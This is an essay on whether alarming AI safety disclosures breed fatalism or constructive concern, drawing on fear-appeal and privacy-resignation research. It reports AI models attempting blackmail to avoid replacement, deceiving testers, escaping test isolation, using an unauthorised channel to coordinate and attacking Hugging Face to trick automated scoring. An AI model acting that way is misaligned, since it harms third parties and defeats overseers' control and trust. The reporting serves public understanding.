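# Whether publicizing alarming AI safety test results breeds fatalism or constructive concern

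## What AI companies disclose about dangerous test results, and how the public hears of it

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour and publish some of what they find. A disclosure is a public account by a company or outside evaluator of dangerous behaviour a model showed in a test, or of an incident during one. Since 2025, disclosures have described models that attempted blackmail, deceived their testers and escaped the environments meant to contain them. News outlets and social media have spread these accounts to a very large audience, most of whom can do little about the danger alone.

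People disagree about the effect of publicizing alarming AI safety test results. It might breed fatalism, the belief that a danger is real but nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Or it might breed constructive concern, which combines worry with an accurate idea of the danger and a willingness to support action on it. Researchers have asked the same question for decades about warnings on disease, nuclear war and climate change. The evidence on AI is much newer, and it starts with what the companies wrote and what reached the public.

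### From the system card to the headline

In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 along with a 120-page system card. Companies publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A few paragraphs under the heading "Opportunistic blackmail" received a lot of press coverage.

Anthropic's testers had set the model up as an assistant at a fictional company and given it access to invented emails. From the emails it could learn that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They left it only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement, because when the model had other options it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as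 emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The most widely reported figure was 84%, the share of test runs in which the model attempted blackmail. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so testers repeat a scenario and count how often a behaviour appears. This figure came from one version of the scenario, in which the emails described the replacement as sharing the model's values and being more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. The 84% therefore applies only to this particular company, set of emails, instruction and pair of choices, and nobody can use it to work out how likely Claude is to blackmail a customer.

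In assessing its own model, Anthropic wrote that such extreme acts were rare and hard to elicit in the finished version, though more common than in earlier models, and that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk. The card also included an assessment by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it either inside or outside the company. Anthropic attributed much of what Apollo saw to that version's readiness to obey harmful instructions.

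Headlines left out most of these details. One of the plainest was Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% but neither the fictional setting nor the two options. It also quoted Apollo's finding that the model deceived strategically more than any other Apollo had studied, without mentioning that Apollo had studied an early version. Someone who saw only the headlines would have learned that Claude blackmails people, but not that the test was fictional. The articles did include this context. Axios explained that the emails were fictional, and Fortune (2025) said in its first sentence that the test was.

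Goldman's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025) followed the reaction in the days after. Some people on social media said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic, and Goldman worried that other companies would publish less as a result. She wanted more openness, with enough context for the public to understand it, but thought no one had yet worked out how to provide both. Anthropic later added context. According to Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, it tested 16 models in a follow-up study and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own.

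### The Hugging Face incident

The blackmail test put no real person or company at risk, but an incident in July 2026 did. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack.

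Five days later, on July 21, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, published a notice that its own models were responsible. It had been measuring how well they could attack software and had deliberately turned off some of the usual safeguards. It had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet, but the models got onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems.

The public account grew in pieces over the next five weeks:

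- On July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline, according to Fortune (2026).
- On July 28 it added to the notice that the more capable of the models was a research prototype never meant for release, and that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.
- On July 29 it named two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as reviewers. Hugging Face published its own detailed account the same day, and a Fortune headline, on Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, made the comparison for its readers.
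- On August 26 OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood a 91-page one covering July 7 to 13.

In July, OpenAI described models so fixed on a test that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. The August documents gave a different motive. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood found that the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) already had a way to produce answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

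OpenAI's later account also made the timing look worse. The July notice credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary OpenAI published alongside the full report, acknowledges that an OpenAI team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access as early as late May. The alert that led to the discovery came only on July 19, about a week after the agents got into Hugging Face. Anyone who read the news on July 21 and didn't follow it further was left with a milder version of events than OpenAI eventually gave.

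OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised changes, including stricter isolation of test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during training and testing of its more capable systems. It said it would train models to stop, or ask, when a task is broken or impossible. It also set clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can halt a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the company's hindsight estimate is right, a remedy existed that nobody had applied to these tests.

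Press coverage varied more than it had for the blackmail result. Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, was sober and close to the notice. Other outlets wrote that the system had gone "rogue", a word that the experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagreed about. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected it because the system had pursued its assigned task and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepted it as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not of a machine with its own malicious goals. The known damage at that point was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets.

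OpenAI's notice prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, the company reported reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Testers had told the model it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Anthropic wrote that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape in any of these runs, though Fortune's headline the next day, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), suggested otherwise. Anthropic also reported that the oldest model involved recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and kept attacking.

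### An insider's forecast

The warning that reached the most people came from a researcher's resignation, not from a test result or an incident. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) and many others reported. He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

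Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at greater than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

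By September 13 the first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. One person can account for several views, but the number is still very large for a safety resignation. An earlier one, Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024, reached about 6 million. Paddo attributed the difference to replies from current employees confirming what the departing one had written. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought the Hugging Face incident had made the public more receptive. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested.

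Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he was concerned about what racing would lead to, but had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, not based on test runs. It is not unusual within the field. Nolan noted a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

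These accounts also changed details. Coxon's sentence described what AI developers believe. The Fortune headline turned it into his own claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030. He plainly shares the worry, but a report of colleagues' beliefs is a different kind of evidence from a prediction. Paddo's summary applied Hubinger's 10% to "this decade", whereas Hubinger had written "the next decade", which covers several more years.

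### Tests, incidents and forecasts compared

News coverage tends to run these messages together, and they support quite different conclusions.

A staged test can give a precise rate for how often a model does something, but that rate applies only to the conditions the testers chose. People dispute whether the blackmail scenario was too contrived to be informative, but even if it was not, the 84% blackmail rate does not predict how often the model would blackmail someone outside the test.

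Unlike a test result, an incident needs no interpretation to count as real, because it happened to a particular organisation on a particular date. Engineers can look for its causes and sometimes fix them, but it is harder to establish how often to expect another. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, did actual harm. The 84% figure comes from blackmail runs that did none, so the two rates measure different things and comparing them is a mistake.

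A forecast of catastrophe concerns systems that do not exist yet. It depends on the forecaster's judgement, and other informed people can estimate a much lower probability from the same evidence.

Coverage that mixes forecasts about AI with reports of test incidents is easy to find. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, moved from Coxon's posts to the summer's incidents and back within a few paragraphs. It described both companies' models as having "broken out" of their test environments, though Anthropic's had gone through a connection left open by mistake. The OECD's automated incident monitor also has an entry for the resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), which puts a forecast in a catalogue of incidents and hazards.

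Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, reasonably cited the break-ins when he supported Coxon, since they are evidence that developers can lose track of what their agents are doing. But they do not show that the chance of extinction is 10%, or any other number. A reader who thinks the forecast is as well established as the incidents will be too pessimistic. Someone who learns that the blackmail was fictional may just as easily make the opposite mistake and decide that the break-in was fictional too.

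### The vocabulary of warnings

Researchers call a message a *fear appeal* if it describes a threat in order to change what people think or do, like a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. A system card is not much of a fear appeal, since companies write it largely for specialists. A resignation thread that urges colleagues to reconsider their work is much closer to one.

*Threat* means how severe a danger seems and how likely it seems to affect oneself. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be terrible but will never affect them perceives only the first part of the threat.

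Beliefs about the remedy also fall into two kinds. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry out an action, such as "I could write to my senator about AI testing." *Response efficacy* is the belief that the action would reduce the danger, such as "If enough of us wrote, Congress would require outside inspections, and inspections would catch problems." A person can be quite sure they could write the letter and equally sure that it would be useless.

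*Issue salience* is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. A voter might tell a pollster that AI is very dangerous and still rank it ninth, behind prices and health care, when choosing a candidate, so polls that measure only worry can be a poor guide to political pressure.

Experiments compare people who saw a message with people who did not. Researchers usually report the result as an *effect size*, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose people who read about the blackmail test average 64 on a 100-point scale of concern, people who read about something else average 60, and the standard deviation is 20. Then *d* = (64 − 60) / 20 = 0.2, which is small by convention. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of those who read about the test would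 score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

### What can be done, and by whom

Forlini (2026) writes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that, two days after Coxon's posts, the subject came up in a group chat of journalists who do not cover technology, and an arts reporter asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". She had no answer to pass on. She complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and that he had appealed mainly to other AI researchers. This was a little unfair, since paddo quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But that line does not explain how readers who supported a ban could help bring one about.

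Her friend's question applies to every message described so far. Does the audience learn from it what can be done, and who can do it?

| Message | Action it named | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail result, May 2025 (Anthropic) | None for blackmail; a nearby passage advised care with instructions that invite the model to act boldly | People setting up the model |
| Break-in notice, July 16, 2026 (Hugging Face) | Replace access tokens, check recent account activity, email the security team | Any Hugging Face user |
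| Notice and later account, July 21 and August 26 (OpenAI) | Isolation, monitoring, retraining, escalation rules; security teams could apply for access to its models for defence | OpenAI and security professionals |
| Three incidents, July 30 (Anthropic) | Review old test runs for similar cases | Other AI companies |
| Coxon's resignation, September 8 (paddo) | Call for different working conditions; perhaps a temporary ban | AI researchers; for a ban, nobody specified |
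| Hubinger's reply, September 2026 (Nolan) | None; he wrote that there was no plan yet | Nobody |

Only Hugging Face's notice fully told ordinary readers what they could do, and it dealt with the smallest of these dangers, a possibly compromised account. The other companies mostly described what they would do themselves, which may reassure people who trust them. The two September messages had the largest audience and the most serious subject, but they gave the general public almost nothing to act on. Some people responded on their own by urging one another on social media to call their legislators, while others may have tried not to think about the danger.

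## Fatalism, denial, disengagement and constructive concern

Most people who saw Coxon's posts in September 2026 presumably did nothing about them. Some may have believed the warning and thought the situation hopeless. Others may have refused to believe it, or soon forgotten it. Researchers can separate these responses by asking people whether they believe the danger is real, whether they think anything can change it, and whether they still pay attention to it.

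| Response | Is the danger real? | Can anything change it? | Still paying attention? | Survey items that could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Yes | No | Yes or no | "Nothing that people or governments do will change how AI turns out" |
| Denial | No, because the thought is distressing | Seldom considered | Yes or no | "Reports of dangerous AI are exaggerated", then evidence that meets the person's stated reason |
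| Disengagement | Yes or no | Yes or no | No | How often the person follows AI news, compared with a year ago |
| Constructive concern | Yes | Yes, possibly | Yes | Worry, a short quiz on the facts, and willingness to back a particular measure |

Disengagement is only a lack of attention, so a fatalist can also be disengaged. Denial is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on a motive. If one person tells a pollster that the danger is not real because the evidence looks weak, and another says the same because the thought is unbearable, only the second is in denial.

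The wordings in the table are illustrations, but climate researchers have used similar ones. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that separated two kinds of pessimism among people who accepted that climate change was happening. People with *fatalistic doubt* agreed that "humans can't affect global warming/climate change because you can't fight Mother Nature". People with *constructive doubt* agreed that most people are unwilling to take individual action. Those with constructive doubt were more willing to do things like contact officials, while those with fatalistic doubt were less willing. A single question about optimism would not have distinguished the two groups.

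### Five invented respondents

Ruth expects AI to cause a catastrophe, but when a pollster reads her a list of ten issues, she ranks AI last. She may be a fatalist who sees no point in asking a candidate to fix something unfixable, or she may think strict laws would help but care more about her rent. To find out which, the pollster would have to ask her whether any law or treaty would make the catastrophe less likely.

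Tom says, correctly, that the blackmail test was staged. If he concludes that the result reveals little about how Claude treats its customers, he is weighing evidence, and he may also have sound reasons to distrust what a company publishes about its own product. His response to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened to a real company, would be a better test of whether he is in denial. If his only objection was the staging, he should take the break-in more seriously than the blackmail. If he is in denial, he will probably find a new objection, and then another when someone answers that one. The test is imperfect, because someone who is just stubborn might do the same.

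Carol stopped reading AI news because it was keeping her awake. She is disengaged, and she is dealing with her fear rather than the danger, which psychologists call *fear control*. But she has not changed her mind about the danger. If she reads a monthly summary and still votes on the issue, she has cut down on news without abandoning the issue.

People can also disengage without distress. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how public talk of extinction faded a few years ago, after more than 30,000 people had signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development. People began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and moved on, perhaps without ever deciding that the warnings were wrong.

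Fatalism is the belief that no one can change the outcome, even by acting together, so a person can disengage without being a fatalist. Leo, for example, never votes on the basis of AI policy because he thinks one vote changes nothing. He is probably right, since a single vote changes the winner only when the election would otherwise be tied or within one vote. But he may well think that a million voters could change the law.

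Nina is worried and writes to her senator. Whether her concern is constructive depends on what the letter says. It is constructive if she asks for outside inspections because OpenAI's models got into a real company's systems during a test. If she writes that Claude blackmails 84% of its users, she is still worried and active, but she is wrong about the danger, and a senator's assistant who checks the claim will have a reason to ignore her.

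### Why inaction is hard to interpret

Ruth, Tom, Carol and Leo all appear to do nothing about AI, and so does a person who has read the same reports and judged the danger small. But different things would motivate them. Leo might act if he found a large enough group to join, whereas a fatalist would first need convincing that the group could achieve anything.

Privacy research has found that people's behaviour can reveal little about their attitudes. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper asked 1,506 American internet users whether they would let their supermarket collect information about their purchases in return for discounts, and 43% said yes. Only 32% of those who accepted thought such trades were fair in general, although marketers treat acceptance as a sign that people consider the trade fair. The researchers classed 57% of those who accepted as *resigned*, meaning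 that they agreed with the statement "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online" and also said they had come to accept that they had little control.

The researchers concluded that many people appear to trade their data for benefits because they are resigned, but their data support only a weaker claim. People who took the discount were no more resigned than the sample as a whole, 58% of whom were resigned, and the researchers found no statistical relationship between resignation and accepting the offer. Taking the discount is therefore almost useless as a sign of resignation, and inaction on AI may be just as poor a sign of fatalism.

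### Small influence and learned helplessness

Probabilities are a precise way to separate fatalism from a realistic sense of having little influence. Suppose Leo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks strict inspection laws would cut it to 4%. His own vote makes no visible difference:

- P(catastrophe | Leo votes) ≈ P(catastrophe | Leo stays home) ≈ 10%
- P(catastrophe | strict inspection laws) = 4%

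A fatalist would give the same estimate of the risk in every case, including the one with the laws, however high or low that estimate is. Someone who puts the risk at 5% whatever anybody does is therefore a fatalist, while someone who puts it at 90%, but at 20% with an international treaty, is not. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is very alarming, but it is a conditional warning that leaves open the possibility that nobody builds it.

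Pollsters who ask only about personal influence will miss this difference. According to the news publisher CNHI, 81% of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they were concerned about how companies use their data, and 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference, a view Leo would have shared.

Another distinct response is *learned helplessness*, in which someone who has repeatedly failed to control something unpleasant stops trying, even once control becomes possible. In the best-known experiment, from 1967, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Some of the dogs could end the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. The researchers then put the dogs in a box where they could escape further shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had been unable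 to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape.

Learned helplessness comes from experience and outlasts the conditions that made it reasonable. Leo would change his estimate at once if he moved to a village with forty voters, but a helpless person might not try even there. Fatalism requires no experience of failure, and a person could pick it up from one article. Most people have never tried to influence an AI company, so learned helplessness probably doesn't explain how they react to a headline. It is more plausible for a campaigner whose bills have failed three years in a row, or an employee whose manager keeps overruling objections to AI tools.

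### Digital resignation

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define *digital resignation* as the condition of people who want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to, and they consider it a rational response. Turow and Draper's 2015 report cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one comes across would take 25 days a year, so giving up on reading them is not a mistake. This rationality is the main difference between digital resignation and learned helplessness, in which people give up even though trying would work.

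Draper and Turow also argue that companies help produce the resignation they benefit from. Route Fifty's *Why people don’t demand data privacy* (2025) explains that companies often deliberately make the options for limiting data collection confusing and inconvenient, which discourages people from using them. People then come to see the collection as inevitable and stop demanding anything better. In an interview for Policy & Internet's *We aren’t “rational actors” when it comes to privacy*, Draper said that privacy settings create an illusion of control and encourage people to blame themselves when something goes wrong. She cited the anthropologists Peter Benson and Stuart Kirsch, who have described companies cultivating resignation to discourage collective action. In her view, companies can have this effect whether or not they intend it.

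The claim about collective action is the weakest part of the argument. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies’ Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,014 US adults in 2022 and found that 74% were resigned, but 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information. At least 53% of adults were therefore in both groups, so most resigned people had not given up on government and were not fatalists. However, calling regulation urgent in a survey takes much less effort than campaigning for it, and resignation may still reduce campaigning.

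Resignation seems to have risen sharply, from 58% in 2015 to 74% in 2022, but the researchers changed the question between the two surveys. In 2015 they asked whether people had "come to accept" having little control, and in 2022 whether they had "come to believe" it, which a person can do without accepting it. They also moved from telephone interviews to a mostly online survey. Because of these changes, nobody can tell how much of the rise is real.

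In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. This pattern had almost disappeared by 2022, when the published shares imply that about 77% of people who passed a quiz on data practices were resigned, compared with 74% of those who failed, a difference within sampling error. Neither survey is evidence that knowledge alone makes people feel more in control.

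Resignation also differs from indifference. Only 18% of the people surveyed in 2022 said they didn't care what companies learned about them. Lutz and Hoffmann's *Privacy cynicism* also treats resignation as separate from mistrust, powerlessness and uncertainty. Separating resignation from mistrust is useful in discussing AI, since a person may distrust OpenAI completely and still expect government inspectors to keep it in check.

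### Talk of AI as inevitable

In *Down with AI doom*, Kate Devlin (2026), a professor of AI and society at King's College London, objects to *technological determinism*, the idea that technology simply arrives and society adapts. Devlin argues that this view ignores the people who make the decisions, "making change seem inevitable when it is actually a choice". If companies spread this view and it leads people to give up, Draper and Turow's argument applies to AI as well.

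Companies do spread the idea that AI is inevitable. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found inevitability to be a common theme. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach also noticed that industry representatives contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable while warning that too much regulation would hold it back.

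Leach believes senators took these ideas from industry, but the transcripts don't show who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Leach includes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an example but acknowledges that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable. Blumenthal was chairing hearings on how to regulate AI, so his doubts about a pause did not make him fatalistic about every remedy.

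The comparison with privacy only partly works. Confusing settings get in people's way whatever they believe, whereas talk of inevitability affects only those who hear it and find it convincing. The talk may also be partly true. If one company stops on its own, its competitors may carry on. This is Leo's problem on a larger scale, and in neither case does it show that they couldn't all stop together. Critics who insist that AI will certainly kill everyone also encourage people to give up, though they don't profit from it.

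There is little evidence on whether talk of AI's inevitability has this effect. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), a study of discussions about medical AI, found that people who saw its adoption as inevitable put less emphasis on reducing the risks and more on adapting to them. This fits Draper and Turow's argument, but it doesn't show that hearing AI called inevitable caused the attitude. The researchers also classed some people as "resigned" who thought medical AI was not yet capable enough to create the risks on a large scale. Those people doubted the danger rather than accepting it and feeling powerless.

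Devlin's own survey suggests that powerlessness doesn't always lead to passivity. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70% of 2,055 UK adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI, yet 42% deliberately limited their use of it. Devlin writes that feeling powerless is making people more resentful of technology companies, citing copyright lawsuits, marches against data centres and tens of thousands of letters to MPs about private data. None of these concerned catastrophic risk, where people may find it harder to know what to ask for.

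### What makes concern constructive

Worry about AI is constructive when it is accurate, in proportion to the evidence, lasting and aimed at someone who can act. It can also be useless or even harmful.

Accuracy means knowing, for example, which reported events were staged and which were real. Researchers could measure it with a true-or-false quiz like the one Turow and colleagues used for privacy. Proportion means giving the facts the right weight. If Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade is right, survival is still much more likely. A person who stops saving for retirement has therefore overreacted, but treating the risk as zero is a worse mistake.

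Concern has to last because facts take time to emerge and remedies take time to put in place. OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face break-in five weeks after its first notice, and passing a law usually takes far longer. But people can stay concerned without reading about it every day, and Carol's monthly summary may be enough.

Finally, a concerned person needs someone to ask and something to ask for. Unlike the statement "AI is terrifying," a letter asking a senator to require outside inspectors to test models before companies use them internally includes both. Sending it doesn't require optimism, since Nina could do so while expecting the senator to ignore it.

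Concern can be constructive whether a person wants AI development to stop or continue. Suppose a nurse reads OpenAI's August report, accepts that the danger is real, and decides that better isolation and monitoring would be enough to control it. She writes to her representative in favour of mandatory incident reports and against a pause, because she wants better diagnostic tools for her patients. Her concern is as constructive as that of an equally well-informed neighbour who writes to ask for a ban.

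Real organisations hold positions like the nurse's. The British think tank IPPR proposes in *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026) that government steer AI towards its most valuable uses and help priority sectors adopt it. According to the technology news site DIGIT, IPPR also warns that the rush to develop AI could make extreme risks harder for governments to manage.

Some people examine the evidence and conclude that the danger is small. They are neither concerned nor in denial, so a fair survey needs a separate category for them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 42% of US voters expect AI to be more helpful than harmful and 39% expect the opposite. The figures don't show how many of the optimists have examined the evidence and how many have avoided it.

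The term favours people who inform themselves and act over people who don't. This value judgement has limits. Someone caring for a dying parent may have excellent reasons to pay no attention to AI, and calling her disengaged describes her without criticising her.

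## Whether fear without a remedy backfires, in theory and in health experiments

Carol stopped reading AI news because it was keeping her awake, which addressed her fear but not the danger. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how often warnings make people react this way, and many think it happens mainly when a message frightens people without offering a remedy they believe in. If they are right, the AI warnings of 2025 and 2026 should have driven many readers away, since hardly any told ordinary people what to do. Most of the evidence comes from health experiments, and it supports a weaker claim than the theory makes.

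### From dental lectures to protection motivation theory

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which high-school students heard one of three lectures on tooth decay. All three gave the same advice on brushing. The most frightening lecture showed gruesome pictures and warned of infection and painful treatment, the second was milder, and the third barely mentioned these dangers. A week later the researchers asked the students how they were brushing. The share of students who had moved towards the advice, minus the share who had got worse, was 36% for the mildest lecture, 22% for the middle one and 8% for the most frightening.

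Janis and Feshbach thought the frightened students had defended themselves against the lecture. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they identified three defences: people stop paying attention to the topic, become hostile to whoever is delivering the message, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the danger. The list includes denial and disengagement but not fatalism, since a fatalist accepts that the danger is real.

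Janis later explained the result with a theory of fear as a drive, something like hunger. As *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes it, fear is unpleasant, so people adopt whatever relieves it. They take the recommended action if it seems likely to work and otherwise ignore the danger. Some fear therefore helps persuade people, but too much makes them ignore the danger, so a graph of persuasion against fear is shaped like an upside-down U. This curve is hard to refute because, if a more frightening message works better, a defender can reply that it was not yet frightening enough to pass the peak.

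The dental experiment is also poor evidence about fear without a remedy, because every student who heard a lecture got the advice on brushing. Howard Leventhal and two colleagues came closer to testing this in 1965, when they gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. About 28% of the students went for an injection if they also received a campus map showing the health centre and planned when to go, compared with 3% of those who got only the warning and a general recommendation. Making the booklet more frightening had no detectable effect on who went.

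In Janis's theory, people protect themselves to feel less afraid. Leventhal proposed in 1970 that people respond to the danger and to the fear in parallel. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* places this view between Janis's theory and those that followed. Trying to reduce the danger is *danger control*, while trying to reduce the fear, as Carol did, is *fear control*. A smoker might do both in one afternoon by booking an appointment at a clinic and covering up the picture on the cigarette packet. Evidence that people are avoiding a message therefore does not prove that they are doing nothing about the danger.

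Ronald Rogers's *protection motivation theory*, from 1975, concentrates on beliefs rather than feelings. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, divide these beliefs into two groups:

- *Threat appraisal* covers how severe the danger is, how vulnerable the person is to it, and how rewarding it would be to carry on as before.
- *Coping appraisal* covers response efficacy (whether the action would work), self-efficacy (whether the person could do it) and the costs of doing it. Rogers added self-efficacy in a 1983 revision.

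The two appraisals determine how strongly someone intends to act and affect how much they rely on denial, distraction and avoidance, which the theory calls maladaptive coping. A smoker who fears cancer but thinks the damage is already done has more reason to avoid thinking about cancer than to quit.

Hundreds of studies have used the theory. According to Balla and Hagger, two meta-analyses (statistical combinations of many studies) found that people's intentions and behaviour tended to be more strongly linked to their beliefs about coping than to their beliefs about the threat. But these were simple correlations, and someone who already exercises every day will probably report that exercise is easy. Balla and Hagger also complain that researchers seldom measure maladaptive coping or test whether a threat motivates people more when they feel able to cope. These parts of the theory matter most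 for deciding whether fear without a remedy backfires.

### Witte's model

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, combined the ideas of Janis, Leventhal and Rogers into the *extended parallel process model*, which tries to explain why some frightening messages fail. In the model, a reader responds to a warning in stages:

1. The reader judges the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message.
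2. If the threat seems both severe and likely, the reader becomes afraid, and the fear gives them a reason to ask what can be done.
3. The reader judges both response efficacy and self-efficacy.
4. If efficacy seems high enough, they turn to danger control and think about how to act.
5. If efficacy seems too low, they remain afraid and turn to fear control. They may deny the danger, avoid the subject or decide that the messenger is manipulating them.

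According to HC3's *The Extended Parallel Processing Model*, a guide for health campaigners, the threat determines how motivated people are to act, and their confidence in the remedy determines what they do.

Beyond predicting that remedies help, the model predicts that a more frightening message will make people less likely to act once they think the threat outweighs anything they can do about it. If such people didn't respond to a warning, a campaigner who followed it with a more alarming one would make matters worse.

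In Witte's model, fatalism, the belief that nothing will work, is extremely low response efficacy, so it comes before fear control and helps cause it. The model can therefore predict that a frightened fatalist will avoid the subject or deny the danger. It is much less useful for predicting whether reading a system card makes someone a fatalist.

#### A worked example

Witte and several colleagues later turned the model into a short questionnaire for health workers, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale. People rate their agreement with six statements about threat and six about efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The health worker then subtracts the threat total from the efficacy total. A positive result predicts danger control, and a negative one predicts fear control.

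Suppose Carol fills in a version about AI after reading OpenAI's July notice on the Hugging Face break-in. She strongly agrees with most of the threat statements, scoring 26, but doubts most of the efficacy statements, scoring 14.

14 − 26 = −12

The model predicts that Carol will control her fear, which fits what she did. A health worker following the scale would not frighten her further and would tell her about something useful she could do.

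But threat and efficacy have no common unit, so the result of subtracting 26 points of threat from 14 points of efficacy depends on how the questionnaire's writers worded the statements. If they replaced "I can influence how companies test AI" with "I can write to my senator about how companies test AI", more people would agree, and Carol's score would rise without any change in her situation.

Comparing Carol with other readers can reverse the prediction. Suppose other readers average 27 on threat, with a standard deviation of 3, and 12 on efficacy, with a standard deviation of 4. Carol is then a third of a standard deviation below average on threat and half a standard deviation above average on efficacy. On this measure, her efficacy exceeds her threat by 0.83 standard deviations, so the same answers predict danger control. But this method isn't correct either, because being more hopeful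 than other readers doesn't prove she is hopeful enough to act. The model doesn't specify where the tipping point is on any scale.

The subtraction also discards information. Someone who scores 10 on threat and 6 on efficacy gets −4, which counts as fear control. Yet the first step of the model implies that a person this unworried would ignore the message. Carol's 14 points could consist of 11 for self-efficacy and 3 for response efficacy, or the reverse, and the two cases need different remedies.

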